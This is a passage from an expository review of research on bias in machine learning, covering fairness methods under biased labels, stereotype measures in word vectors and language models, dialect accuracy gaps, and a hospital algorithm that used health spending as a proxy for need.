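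Akpinar and colleagues give a similar warning about test labels. In one of their simulations, a method that removes correlations with group membership from the features seemed to improve the model as the added bias grew, but the improvement was not significant when measured against the true labels. They also tried kinds of bias that Blum and Stangl's theorem does not cover. When they deleted 99% of all cases from the smaller group, a model with an equalized odds requirement matched the true rule for only 69.4% of that group. When they erased one of the three features for the whole group, it matched for 63.5%.

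*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) analyses such experiments mathematically. It assumes that a biased process has distorted data from a fair world, and judges a correction by how accurate the resulting model would be in the fair world. It shows that minimising a fairness measure does not always undo the distortion. For example, if a hospital's labels record health costs instead of illness, selecting equal numbers of patients from each group is not enough, because the corrected model also has to select the patients who are actually ill.

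In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) made 110 biased training sets from each of four common datasets, on income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending, and from a synthetic one. They deleted different shares of the disadvantaged group's positive and negative examples or relabelled some of its positives as negatives, and left the test data unchanged. Many standard fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and an ordinary logistic regression with no fairness requirement was often fairer than they were.

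Three methods stayed stable: a simple form of reweighting, Jiang and Nachum's version of it, and a method that repeatedly adjusts the penalties for violating a fairness requirement. This is better evidence for Jiang and Nachum's method than their own comparisons on real data, which measured error only against labels with the same bias as the training data. But Sharma and colleagues used the datasets' original labels for testing, so their results show resistance only to the added bias, not to any bias already in the records.

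## Past inequality measured in word vectors and online images

Researchers knew the size of the bias they added in experiments, but nobody knows in advance which associations between groups and jobs or qualities a model will learn from ordinary text. Researchers therefore measure the associations in a trained model and compare them with outside figures, such as the share of women in each occupation. They began with word vectors, the embeddings of single words that language software used widely before large language models.

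### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

A word's vector depends on which other words occur near it. *word2vec*, a common method, learns vectors by prediction. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example "please put the knife on the table". Training removes "knife", has the model predict it from its neighbours, and adjusts the vectors to make the right answer more probable. Words that fit the same gaps, such as "knife" and "fork", end up with similar vectors.

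Another method, GloVe, starts from a table of counts, as Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Let Xᵢⱼ be the number of times word j occurs near word i. Training looks for vectors w and u and constants b and c such that

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ,

and gives more weight to common pairs. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

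Counting how often words appear side by side can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers often omit the gender when it is the expected one. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", since it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

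### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to word vectors. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when a pairing fits their associations, such as flowers with pleasant words. The version for vectors, called WEAT, replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

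To test whether science words are more "male" than arts words, one first computes for each word

s(word) = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words.

The effect size is the average s of the science words minus the average s of the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of s over the words in both groups. Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers, where "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1).

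| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| chemistry | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| poetry | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| dance | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The science words average 0.44 and the arts words −0.44. The difference of 0.88, divided by the standard deviation of 0.50, gives an effect size of about 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. To see whether this could be luck, one splits the four words into two pairs in every possible way. There are only six ways, including the actual split, so chance alone would produce a result this large one time in six. Longer lists are useful partly because eight words on each side allow 12,870 splits, and partly because many single words have several meanings.

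### Associations and census figures

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. They searched for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers to judge each of 150 pairs. At least half of the workers judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry. Where occupations fell between "she" and "he" correlated moderately with the workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was (a rank correlation of 0.51).

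Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured associations between words using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. The effect size was 1.81 for the association of men's names with career and women's with family, and 1.24 for that of men with science and women with the arts. These figures can't be compared with results from human subjects, because they describe variation among words instead of among people.

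The same vectors contained accurate information about employment. Across 50 occupations, the association of a job title with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the association of a name with female words correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who are women. The study appeared in *Science* in 2017.

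In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) extended the comparison over time. They averaged the vectors of words for women and of words for men, and measured how much closer each occupation was to one average than to the other. In the Google News vectors, this measure explained 46% of the variation in women's share of occupations (on a logarithmic scale). A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 81% of variation explained, but the two studies used different texts, occupations and measures.

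Garg and colleagues used separate word vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on historical American texts. In every decade, occupations with more women were closer to the words for women, and the relationship hardly changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female in any decade. On average, the occupations were closer to the words for men, but this gap shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered them.

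The adjectives most associated with women also changed. They included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. The pattern of associations shifted most sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) reports a weaker link for Japanese texts from 1900 to 1998, with a correlation of 0.364 between women's share of an occupation and the female stereotype in its vector.

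### Comparing places

If word vectors reflect inequality, those trained on text from less equal places should be more biased. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, tested this with English-language tweets from 2018. They trained separate vectors for 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. For each place, they measured how strongly the vectors associated themed lists of words with women or men, and compared the results with 18 international and 5 American statistics on gender gaps.

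In the American data, the gender leaning of words about threats, such as "dangerous" and "scary", explained 51% of the variation in the pay gap. Women earned less relative to men where these words leaned more towards women. Across countries, the gender leaning of words about government explained 28% of the variation in an index of women's political power. Lists of random words never explained more than 9% of the variation in any gap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the largest figures.

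But the strength of the link depends on the method. When Friedman and colleagues compared four ways of training vectors, the figure for threat words and pay ranged from 30% to 61%, and they chose the method that gave the highest figures for use in their other experiments. The result for pay did not hold across countries, where no themed list explained more than 4% of a survey measure of equal pay. Some of the country vectors came from very little text. Mauritius, for example, supplied only 98,000 tweets. English tweets also represent few people in many of the 99 countries.

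### What a correlation can show

Such a correlation shows that the text contains information about the gap, but not why. Unequal pay may affect how people write, attitudes visible in the writing may affect pay, or a third factor, such as a region's main industries, may affect both. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men who feel their masculinity is threatened assert dominance, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not describe causes.

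The measure can also create a correlation. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) examined the finding that word vectors from some American regions associate Black names with unpleasant words, and that this bias predicts racial animus. Training tends to place rare words near negative ones. Black names are rare on social media where few Black people live, and many of the outcomes are strongly related to the size of the Black population. The association test was therefore a noisy measure of how rare the names were. This might also have inflated the 1.41 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for names, although they left out the rarest names.

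A high correlation also doesn't rule out exaggeration. Suppose women hold 20%, 50% and 80% of the jobs in three occupations, and an estimate from text gives 0%, 50% and 100%. The correlation is 1, but the estimate overstates the differences between the occupations. Distances between word vectors have no natural unit, so comparing them with employment figures can't by itself show whether a text reflects the division of labour accurately or overstates it.

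### Mirror or distortion

If the text accurately reflects who does which job, a model that uses the vectors inherits historical bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense, even though the data contain no error. If the text exaggerates the differences between groups, the model inherits measurement error as well.

Garg and colleagues found evidence that word vectors follow gender stereotypes about occupations more closely than they follow the actual makeup of the workforce. When they predicted the bias in the vectors from both employment shares and crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men, only the ratings remained a significant predictor. The ratings and employment shares are strongly related, though, and the raters may not represent the American population.

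Differences in gender stereotypes between countries also don't simply mirror inequality. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied association tests to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. Richer countries tend to do better on indices of gender equality, so a plain record of inequality should generally have shown weaker stereotypes there.

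Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, avoided the problem of units by studying age, which is measured in years. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. But women were consistently younger than men in about 1.4 million online pictures and videos from sources such as Google, YouTube and the film database IMDb. Among pictures of celebrities, whose true ages were known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and about 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

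The researchers then matched 867 categories of people in Google Images to occupations in the census. No census figures give age by gender for each occupation, so they compared whole industries. The age gaps between men and women in the images had a correlation of only 0.13 with the real ones, and some were reversed. In sales, service and production, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the images showed men as older. This tendency to show men as older was slightly stronger for occupations with higher status and pay, with correlations of about 0.1.

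Text contained the same association. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI trained on web text, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories). The text was distorted but still informative, because these associations helped to predict real ages in the census.

Whether a set of images is misleading depends on what it is supposed to represent. The celebrity images record the actual ages of real people and may accurately reflect whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes. They are misleading when someone uses them as evidence about women and men in general, or trains a model on them for that purpose.

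Online images may also influence people's beliefs. In an experiment that 459 Americans completed, Guilbeault and colleagues had one group search Google for pictures of occupations and a control group search for unrelated things such as apples. People who chose a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation as 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and people who chose a picture of a man estimated it as 0.64 years higher. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but participants chose their own pictures, so some of the difference between these two estimates may reflect beliefs they already held.

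### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to take the stereotypes out of finished vectors. They subtracted "he" from "she", "man" from "woman" and so on for ten pairs, and found one direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their position along g. Every other word vector w becomes

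w − (w · g)g,

which they rescale to length 1. A further step places the two words of each gendered pair at equal distances from every neutral word. "Nurse" is then exactly as close to "he" as to "she".

An invented example shows what this leaves behind. Let the first of three numbers be the gender component, with positive values for female.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
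| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| carpenter | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, because the two words also resemble each other in the remaining numbers. The cosine between "nurse" and "carpenter" rises from −0.36 to 0. All three words are now neutral by the chosen measure, but the two stereotypically female jobs are still close together.

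Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real vectors. They examined the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and a later one that trains new GloVe vectors with most of the gender information in the last number, which users can delete. They used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most towards one gender or the other into two clusters by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to recover their original leaning and tested it on 4,000 others.

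| Agreement with the original gender leaning | Ordinary vectors | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, direction removed afterwards | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clusters, gender separated in training | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, direction removed afterwards | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Classifier, gender separated in training | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. A program that sorts résumés could learn from past decisions to prefer some stereotypically male words and extend that preference to other such words, without ever using "he" or "she". In the admissions study, orthogonalizing whole documents also left similar associations in place.

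Some of the grouping is legitimate, so the figures don't mean that nine tenths of the prejudice remains. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar because of their subject. A method that removed all such groupings would also remove much of what makes the vectors useful.

### Tracing a bias to documents

Researchers have also looked for the source of an association in the training text. Brunet and colleagues define a document's contribution as the bias score of vectors trained on the whole collection minus the score of vectors trained without that document. Because retraining once per document would take far too long, they use the slope and curvature of the loss function to estimate how removing a document would change the vectors, and only for the words in the association test.

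They checked the estimates by removing sets of documents from a Wikipedia collection and from 20 years of *New York Times* articles, then retraining the word vectors. The estimated and actual changes agreed almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985. In the *New York Times*, the effect size for associating men with science and women with the arts was 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles with the largest estimated contributions, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. Removing random articles almost never made a significant difference.

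This doesn't mean that so few articles create the whole stereotype. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their test lists, and the vectors of rare words change most when the text is edited. Someone could therefore improve the score by editing a few articles while leaving the associations of other words largely unchanged.

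The articles that most increased the score were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. One of the articles that most reduced the score was about the obstacles women face in astronomy. An editor might find no errors in the obituaries or the list, because they report who had become a scientist and who had received recognition.

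## How social bias forms while language models are trained

Word vectors show which associations a model has learned, but not when it learned them. The developers of some open language models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 780 checkpoints to follow stereotypes from the first step of pre-training to the end of post-training. Many of these checkpoints come from OLMo 2, a family of models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The rest come from other small open models.

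### Scoring a preference for stereotypes

The study mainly uses two collections of test sentences. The revised version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces. Yahia and colleagues divide the logarithm of this probability by the sentence's length, so that long sentences are not at a disadvantage. The model's score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher value. A score above 50% counts as a preference for stereotypes.

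StereoSet has 2,106 similar items. In one of the study's example pairs, the first sentence calls people in Italy lazy and the second calls them diligent.

### The first steps of pre-training

The scores of OLMo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs rose almost at once.

| Training steps | Share of pre-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
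| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the preference forms within the first 6.8% of pre-training, with about two thirds of the total rise in the first 0.5%. The model's general language ability also improved fastest in this early period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are common word combinations, which a model learns the same way it learns to write fluently.

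To test this, they counted words in samples of the text on which OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, an older open model, were trained. For a group word u and a description v, they computed the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))],

where P(u, v) measures how often v occurs within 40 words of u. They then subtracted the PMI of the group with the other description from its PMI with the stereotyped one. Suppose "lazy" occurs 4,000 times in the sample, 40 of them near "Italy", and "diligent" occurs 1,000 times, 5 of them near "Italy". The shares are 1% and 0.5%, so the difference in PMI is log₂(1/0.5) = 1. A positive difference means that the text links the group more closely to the stereotype.

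Before training, this difference was not positively correlated with the models' preferences. From step 2,000 on, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks and in both models, even after adjusting for sentence length and how common the words were. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because frequent word combinations may correlate with other features of the text. A stronger test would be to remove the passages behind an association and retrain the model, as Brunet and colleagues did with word vectors.

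### Random seeds and training data

A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, so the lowest and highest scores correspond to 33 and 47 pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the same as the ten models' scores. The wide range may therefore have little to do with physical appearance itself. For gender, which has 320 pairs, the range was 4.4 points. Developers can't reduce bias by picking a good seed, because a different seed gave the score closest to 50% on each benchmark.

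The choice of training text had mixed effects on bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. All 25 scored above 50% on both benchmarks. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50%, but raised the race score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

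Using a classifier to select educational text had a more consistent effect. All four models trained on text selected this way scored lower on both benchmarks than the model trained on the unfiltered collection. The largest drop on CrowS-Pairs was from 59.2% to 52.0%, but no drop on StereoSet exceeded 2.2 points. Each recipe had only one training run, so the result needs to be checked before this filtering can be considered a reliable way to reduce bias.

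### What post-training changes

Post-training left the overall score of OLMo 2 1B almost unchanged, at 59.7%, but scores in some categories shifted. The race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, while the gender score rose from 62.2% to 65.6% and the nationality score rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

To see whether the model still produced these preferences in the same way, Yahia and colleagues intervened in its internal calculations. They measured the strength of a preference as the average difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, adjusted for length. For gender in OLMo 2 1B just before post-training, this was 0.241. They then added random noise to the model's representation of the group word, which reduced the preference to 0.145. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the original activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) for one word at one layer. The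 effect of restoring them is

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy).

Restoring the group word at the first layer gave a recovery of 0.70, which corresponds to a preference of about 0.21.

In the swap test, the researchers restored activations in the post-trained model using those from the model before post-training, and vice versa. They tested three pairs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At the position just described, recovery with the swapped activations differed by at most 0.024 from recovery with the model's own. Each version could therefore use the other's representation of the group, which suggests that post-training had not replaced it.

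However, the two versions were already very similar, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.99 or higher between their corresponding parameter matrices. Most of their activations may therefore be interchangeable, whatever they represent. Repeating the test with associations unrelated to social groups would show whether stereotypes are unusually persistent.

### Weaknesses of the scores and the models

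Before training, OLMo 2 1B scored 46% overall and only 21% on religion, so 50% is not a neutral baseline. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so its preferences probably depend on how the tokenizer splits each sentence. After pre-training, the religion score had doubled to 43%, which would still indicate a preference against stereotypes if 50% were neutral. The change during training is therefore easier to interpret than the score itself.

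The score also counts a tiny preference the same as a large one, and it can include preferences that have nothing to do with the group. In the activation experiment, noise in the group word removed only about 40% of the gender preference (0.096 of 0.241). Some of the rest may come from other clues to gender in the sentence, but some may come from one description being a more common word than the other.

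Sentence probabilities also differ from the answers a chatbot gives. Yahia and colleagues tried to measure bias in answers with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question describes a janitor and a scientist and asks who failed classes at school, although the text doesn't contain the answer. OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. Since the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, this preference for certain letters can by itself produce a bias score near zero.

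The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters. The experiments on seeds, data and activations used models with 1.5 billion or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Those systems also get much more post-training, and their developers don't publish the checkpoints outsiders would need to repeat the study.

### Differences that answers don't show

A model can represent two groups differently without treating them differently in its answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined whether three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters represent users' expertise differently between groups.

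They wrote statements typical of experts, such as having studied a topic for years, and statements typical of novices. Subtracting the average activations for the novice statements from those for the expert statements gave a direction e. A user's expertise score is the extent to which the model's activations h point that way:

score = (h · e) / (length of e).

With invented activations of two numbers, if e is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2.

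Fuentes and Mueller then asked the models 2,000 work-related questions and added a remark about the user, for example that she is a woman. They compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers, which they calculated from sentence length and vocabulary. Adding e to a model's activations made its answers more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler.

Gender, race and income all shifted the expertise scores, but the shifts did not always match familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones. Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income in all three models, so the income bias could be detected without examining the model's internals. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences.

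In a simulated hiring task with 111 résumés, adding the same direction, e, raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Without this intervention, the models showed no significant differences in hiring rates between groups.

Fuentes and Mueller argue that hidden differences could surface later, for instance after further training. That is possible, but their intervention doesn't show that the differences are large enough to matter, because they chose how strongly to push the activations. It is also unclear what the score means, since rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones in Llama-3-8B. Reading level is only one property of an answer, and two equally complex answers can differ in the quality of their advice.

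Researchers disagree about whether internal measures predict behaviour. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe the evidence as inconclusive. To test the question, they further trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on harmless or harmful examples and blended the resulting models in different proportions. They then measured whether a model's representations of social groups had moved closer to negative statements than they were in the original model.

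Further training also rearranges the representations in general, so comparing two models directly is misleading. Jeliński and colleagues therefore described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. The internal shift correlated with the change in biased or toxic output in 15 of 18 settings. The strongest correlation was −0.84, meaning that output became more biased as a group moved towards the negative statements.

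So internal measures can detect a large change deliberately trained into a model. It is unclear whether they can also predict the effect of the much subtler differences that Fuentes and Mueller found. Jeliński and colleagues did not separate the shift from a change in how readily a model refuses requests, and they say their measure can't identify which groups are affected.

Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training left stereotype scores mostly unchanged, but later training can change a model's bias a great deal. When Jeliński and colleagues trained 21 versions of Llama on mixtures with different shares of harmful examples, most of the change on a stereotype benchmark occurred between 0% and 10%.

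### Dialect compared with artificial noise

A model can also disadvantage people because of how they write. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models on questions in standard American English and on versions of the same questions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The 1,200 questions cover mathematics, programming, logic and planning. All eight models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the AAVE versions. These are the results for six of them when they could reason step by step.

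| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | −1.5 |

One possible cause of the accuracy gap is the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces before a model processes it. It may keep "building" whole but break "buildin" into two pieces, and on average AAVE texts needed 0.07 more pieces per word. Yang therefore had nine models process the questions letter by letter. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so how text is split during use can't fully explain it. The tokenizer might still have contributed during training, when the models learned from text split in the usual way.

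Yang next examined what the models would learn from each version of a question. For any text, one can compute the direction in which training would adjust a model's parameters to make that text more probable. If a model responded mainly to meaning, two versions of the same question should produce similar adjustments. Yang compared the AAVE versions with unrelated questions and with deliberately damaged text.

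| Text compared with a question in standard English | Average similarity of adjustments |
|---|---|
| An unrelated question in standard English | 0.57 |
| Same question, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| Same question, 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| Same question, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| Same question in AAVE | 0.35 |
| Same question, random capitals | 0.34 |
| Same question, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

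By this measure, changing the dialect was about as disruptive as deleting 15% of the characters, and more disruptive than changing the question. But the adjustments depend a lot on spelling and style, since even odd capital letters had a larger effect. The unrelated questions are all written in standard English, which helps explain why they look so similar.

In nine smaller models, AAVE, a dialect that follows regular rules, reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while text with random errors and translations into six other languages reduced it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. General trouble with unfamiliar spelling therefore doesn't explain the whole drop for AAVE.

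This conclusion depends on the two versions of each question having the same meaning. Yang checked this by comparing embeddings, but only on two other collections of texts. In one, the AAVE texts had a similarity of 0.92 to the standard versions, while texts with 5% of their characters replaced had a similarity of 0.96. The check is therefore too coarse to rule out small changes in meaning, which could matter in a logic problem.

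Yang also tested ten reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the language model learns to give higher-scoring ones. The reward models didn't consistently penalise AAVE. On average, they gave slightly higher scores to the standard versions of programming problems and to the AAVE versions of logic and planning problems. So the evidence that post-training adds to the gap is weak. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't show when in training the gap arises.

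### Inheritance and amplification

Changing a model's training text should reduce its bias if the model only reproduces the associations in that text. It may not be enough if the model strengthens them, which researchers call amplification. Suppose 70% of the sentences about nurses in a text use "she". A model that gives "she" a probability of 70% has inherited the association, and one that gives it 90% has amplified it. Even a model that has learned the 70% exactly will amplify the association if it always writes the most probable word, because it will then write "she" every time.

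In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) attributes bias mainly to amplification. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes, predicts a missing word from the words around it. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and compared the probabilities of words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested" with their probabilities when the sentence described a white man. Soetan then checked whether each word appeared more or less often in notes about the racial group described than in notes about white patients.

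Soetan counts a result as amplification if the difference between groups in the model has the opposite sign to the difference in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. This reverses the difference rather than amplifying it in the usual sense. By Soetan's rule, the model that raised "she" from 70% to 90% would count as reflecting its data.

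Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant results contradict the notes, but the paper's tables list only 17 significant results. According to the paper's word frequencies, 13 of these contradict the notes, 3 agree with them, and 1 can't be checked because the paper gives no separate frequencies for white women. Contradictions are common in the listed results too, but many of them are based on very little text. All the frequencies for Black patients are multiples of 1 in 13,000, which suggests a sample of about 13,000 words. If so, "agitated" occurred six times, and five occurrences would have turned two contradictions into agreements. The samples for Hispanic and Asian patients seem to have had fewer than 2,500 words each.

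Soetan acknowledges that the comparison uses a word's overall frequency, while the model predicts the word in a particular sentence. "Refused" can be more common in the notes on one group and still be less likely for that group in the sentences tested. The notes also may not mention a patient's race, so the model couldn't learn from them what tends to follow the word "Black". ClinicalBERT may also have inherited an association from the text BERT was trained on before the hospital notes were added, so a mismatch with the notes alone can't show that the model created it.

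Soetan's results therefore don't contradict those of Yahia and colleagues. Across many sentence pairs, the models Yahia and colleagues tested tended to prefer the wording more closely linked to a group in their training text, which is evidence that they inherited the bias from that text. As with word vectors, however, the correlation doesn't rule out amplification. Measuring amplification would require counting how often each word fills the same kind of gap for each group in all of a model's training text, and comparing those shares with the model's probabilities.

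## Health, arrest and welfare records in deployed systems

Institutions usually train models on records they already keep, such as medical bills, arrests and the results of investigations. Nobody knows in advance how much bias these records contain, so researchers need to compare the predictions with a second measure of the construct the records stand in for. The best-documented case comes from an American hospital, where researchers had the model's scores, its label and separate evidence about the patients' health.

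### Health spending as a proxy for need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Because the programmes are expensive, they use algorithms to select candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial one. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

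The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but does not use race. Its label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year, a proxy for health need. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

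Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores, according to laboratory results and other measurements.

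Checking the scores against the label, spending, would have missed this. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group, and the algorithm was close to calibrated for spending. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, a difference of about 4%, compared with a 26% difference in illness at the cut-off.

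Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. If each condition led to $10,000 of spending for a White patient and $8,000 for a Black patient, a perfect prediction of $40,000 would describe a White patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. More accurate predictions of spending can't remove this gap in illness.

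The lower spending has several possible causes. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Their own data don't show how much each cause contributes, but the label is a poor measure of need whichever cause matters most.

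### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three left out race and differed only in their labels. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
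|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models otherwise performed similarly, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label didn't matter.

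The best-known figure from Obermeyer and colleagues comes from a separate simulation, in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, which is not available when an algorithm makes its predictions, so 46.5% is not the share that a new label would produce.

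Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but their judgment had little effect on the share of Black patients in the programme, which was 19.2%. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement is expected because the new label included health, which the test also measured. The result shows that the bias in the scores could be reduced, but not that patients became healthier.

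### Checking one proxy against another

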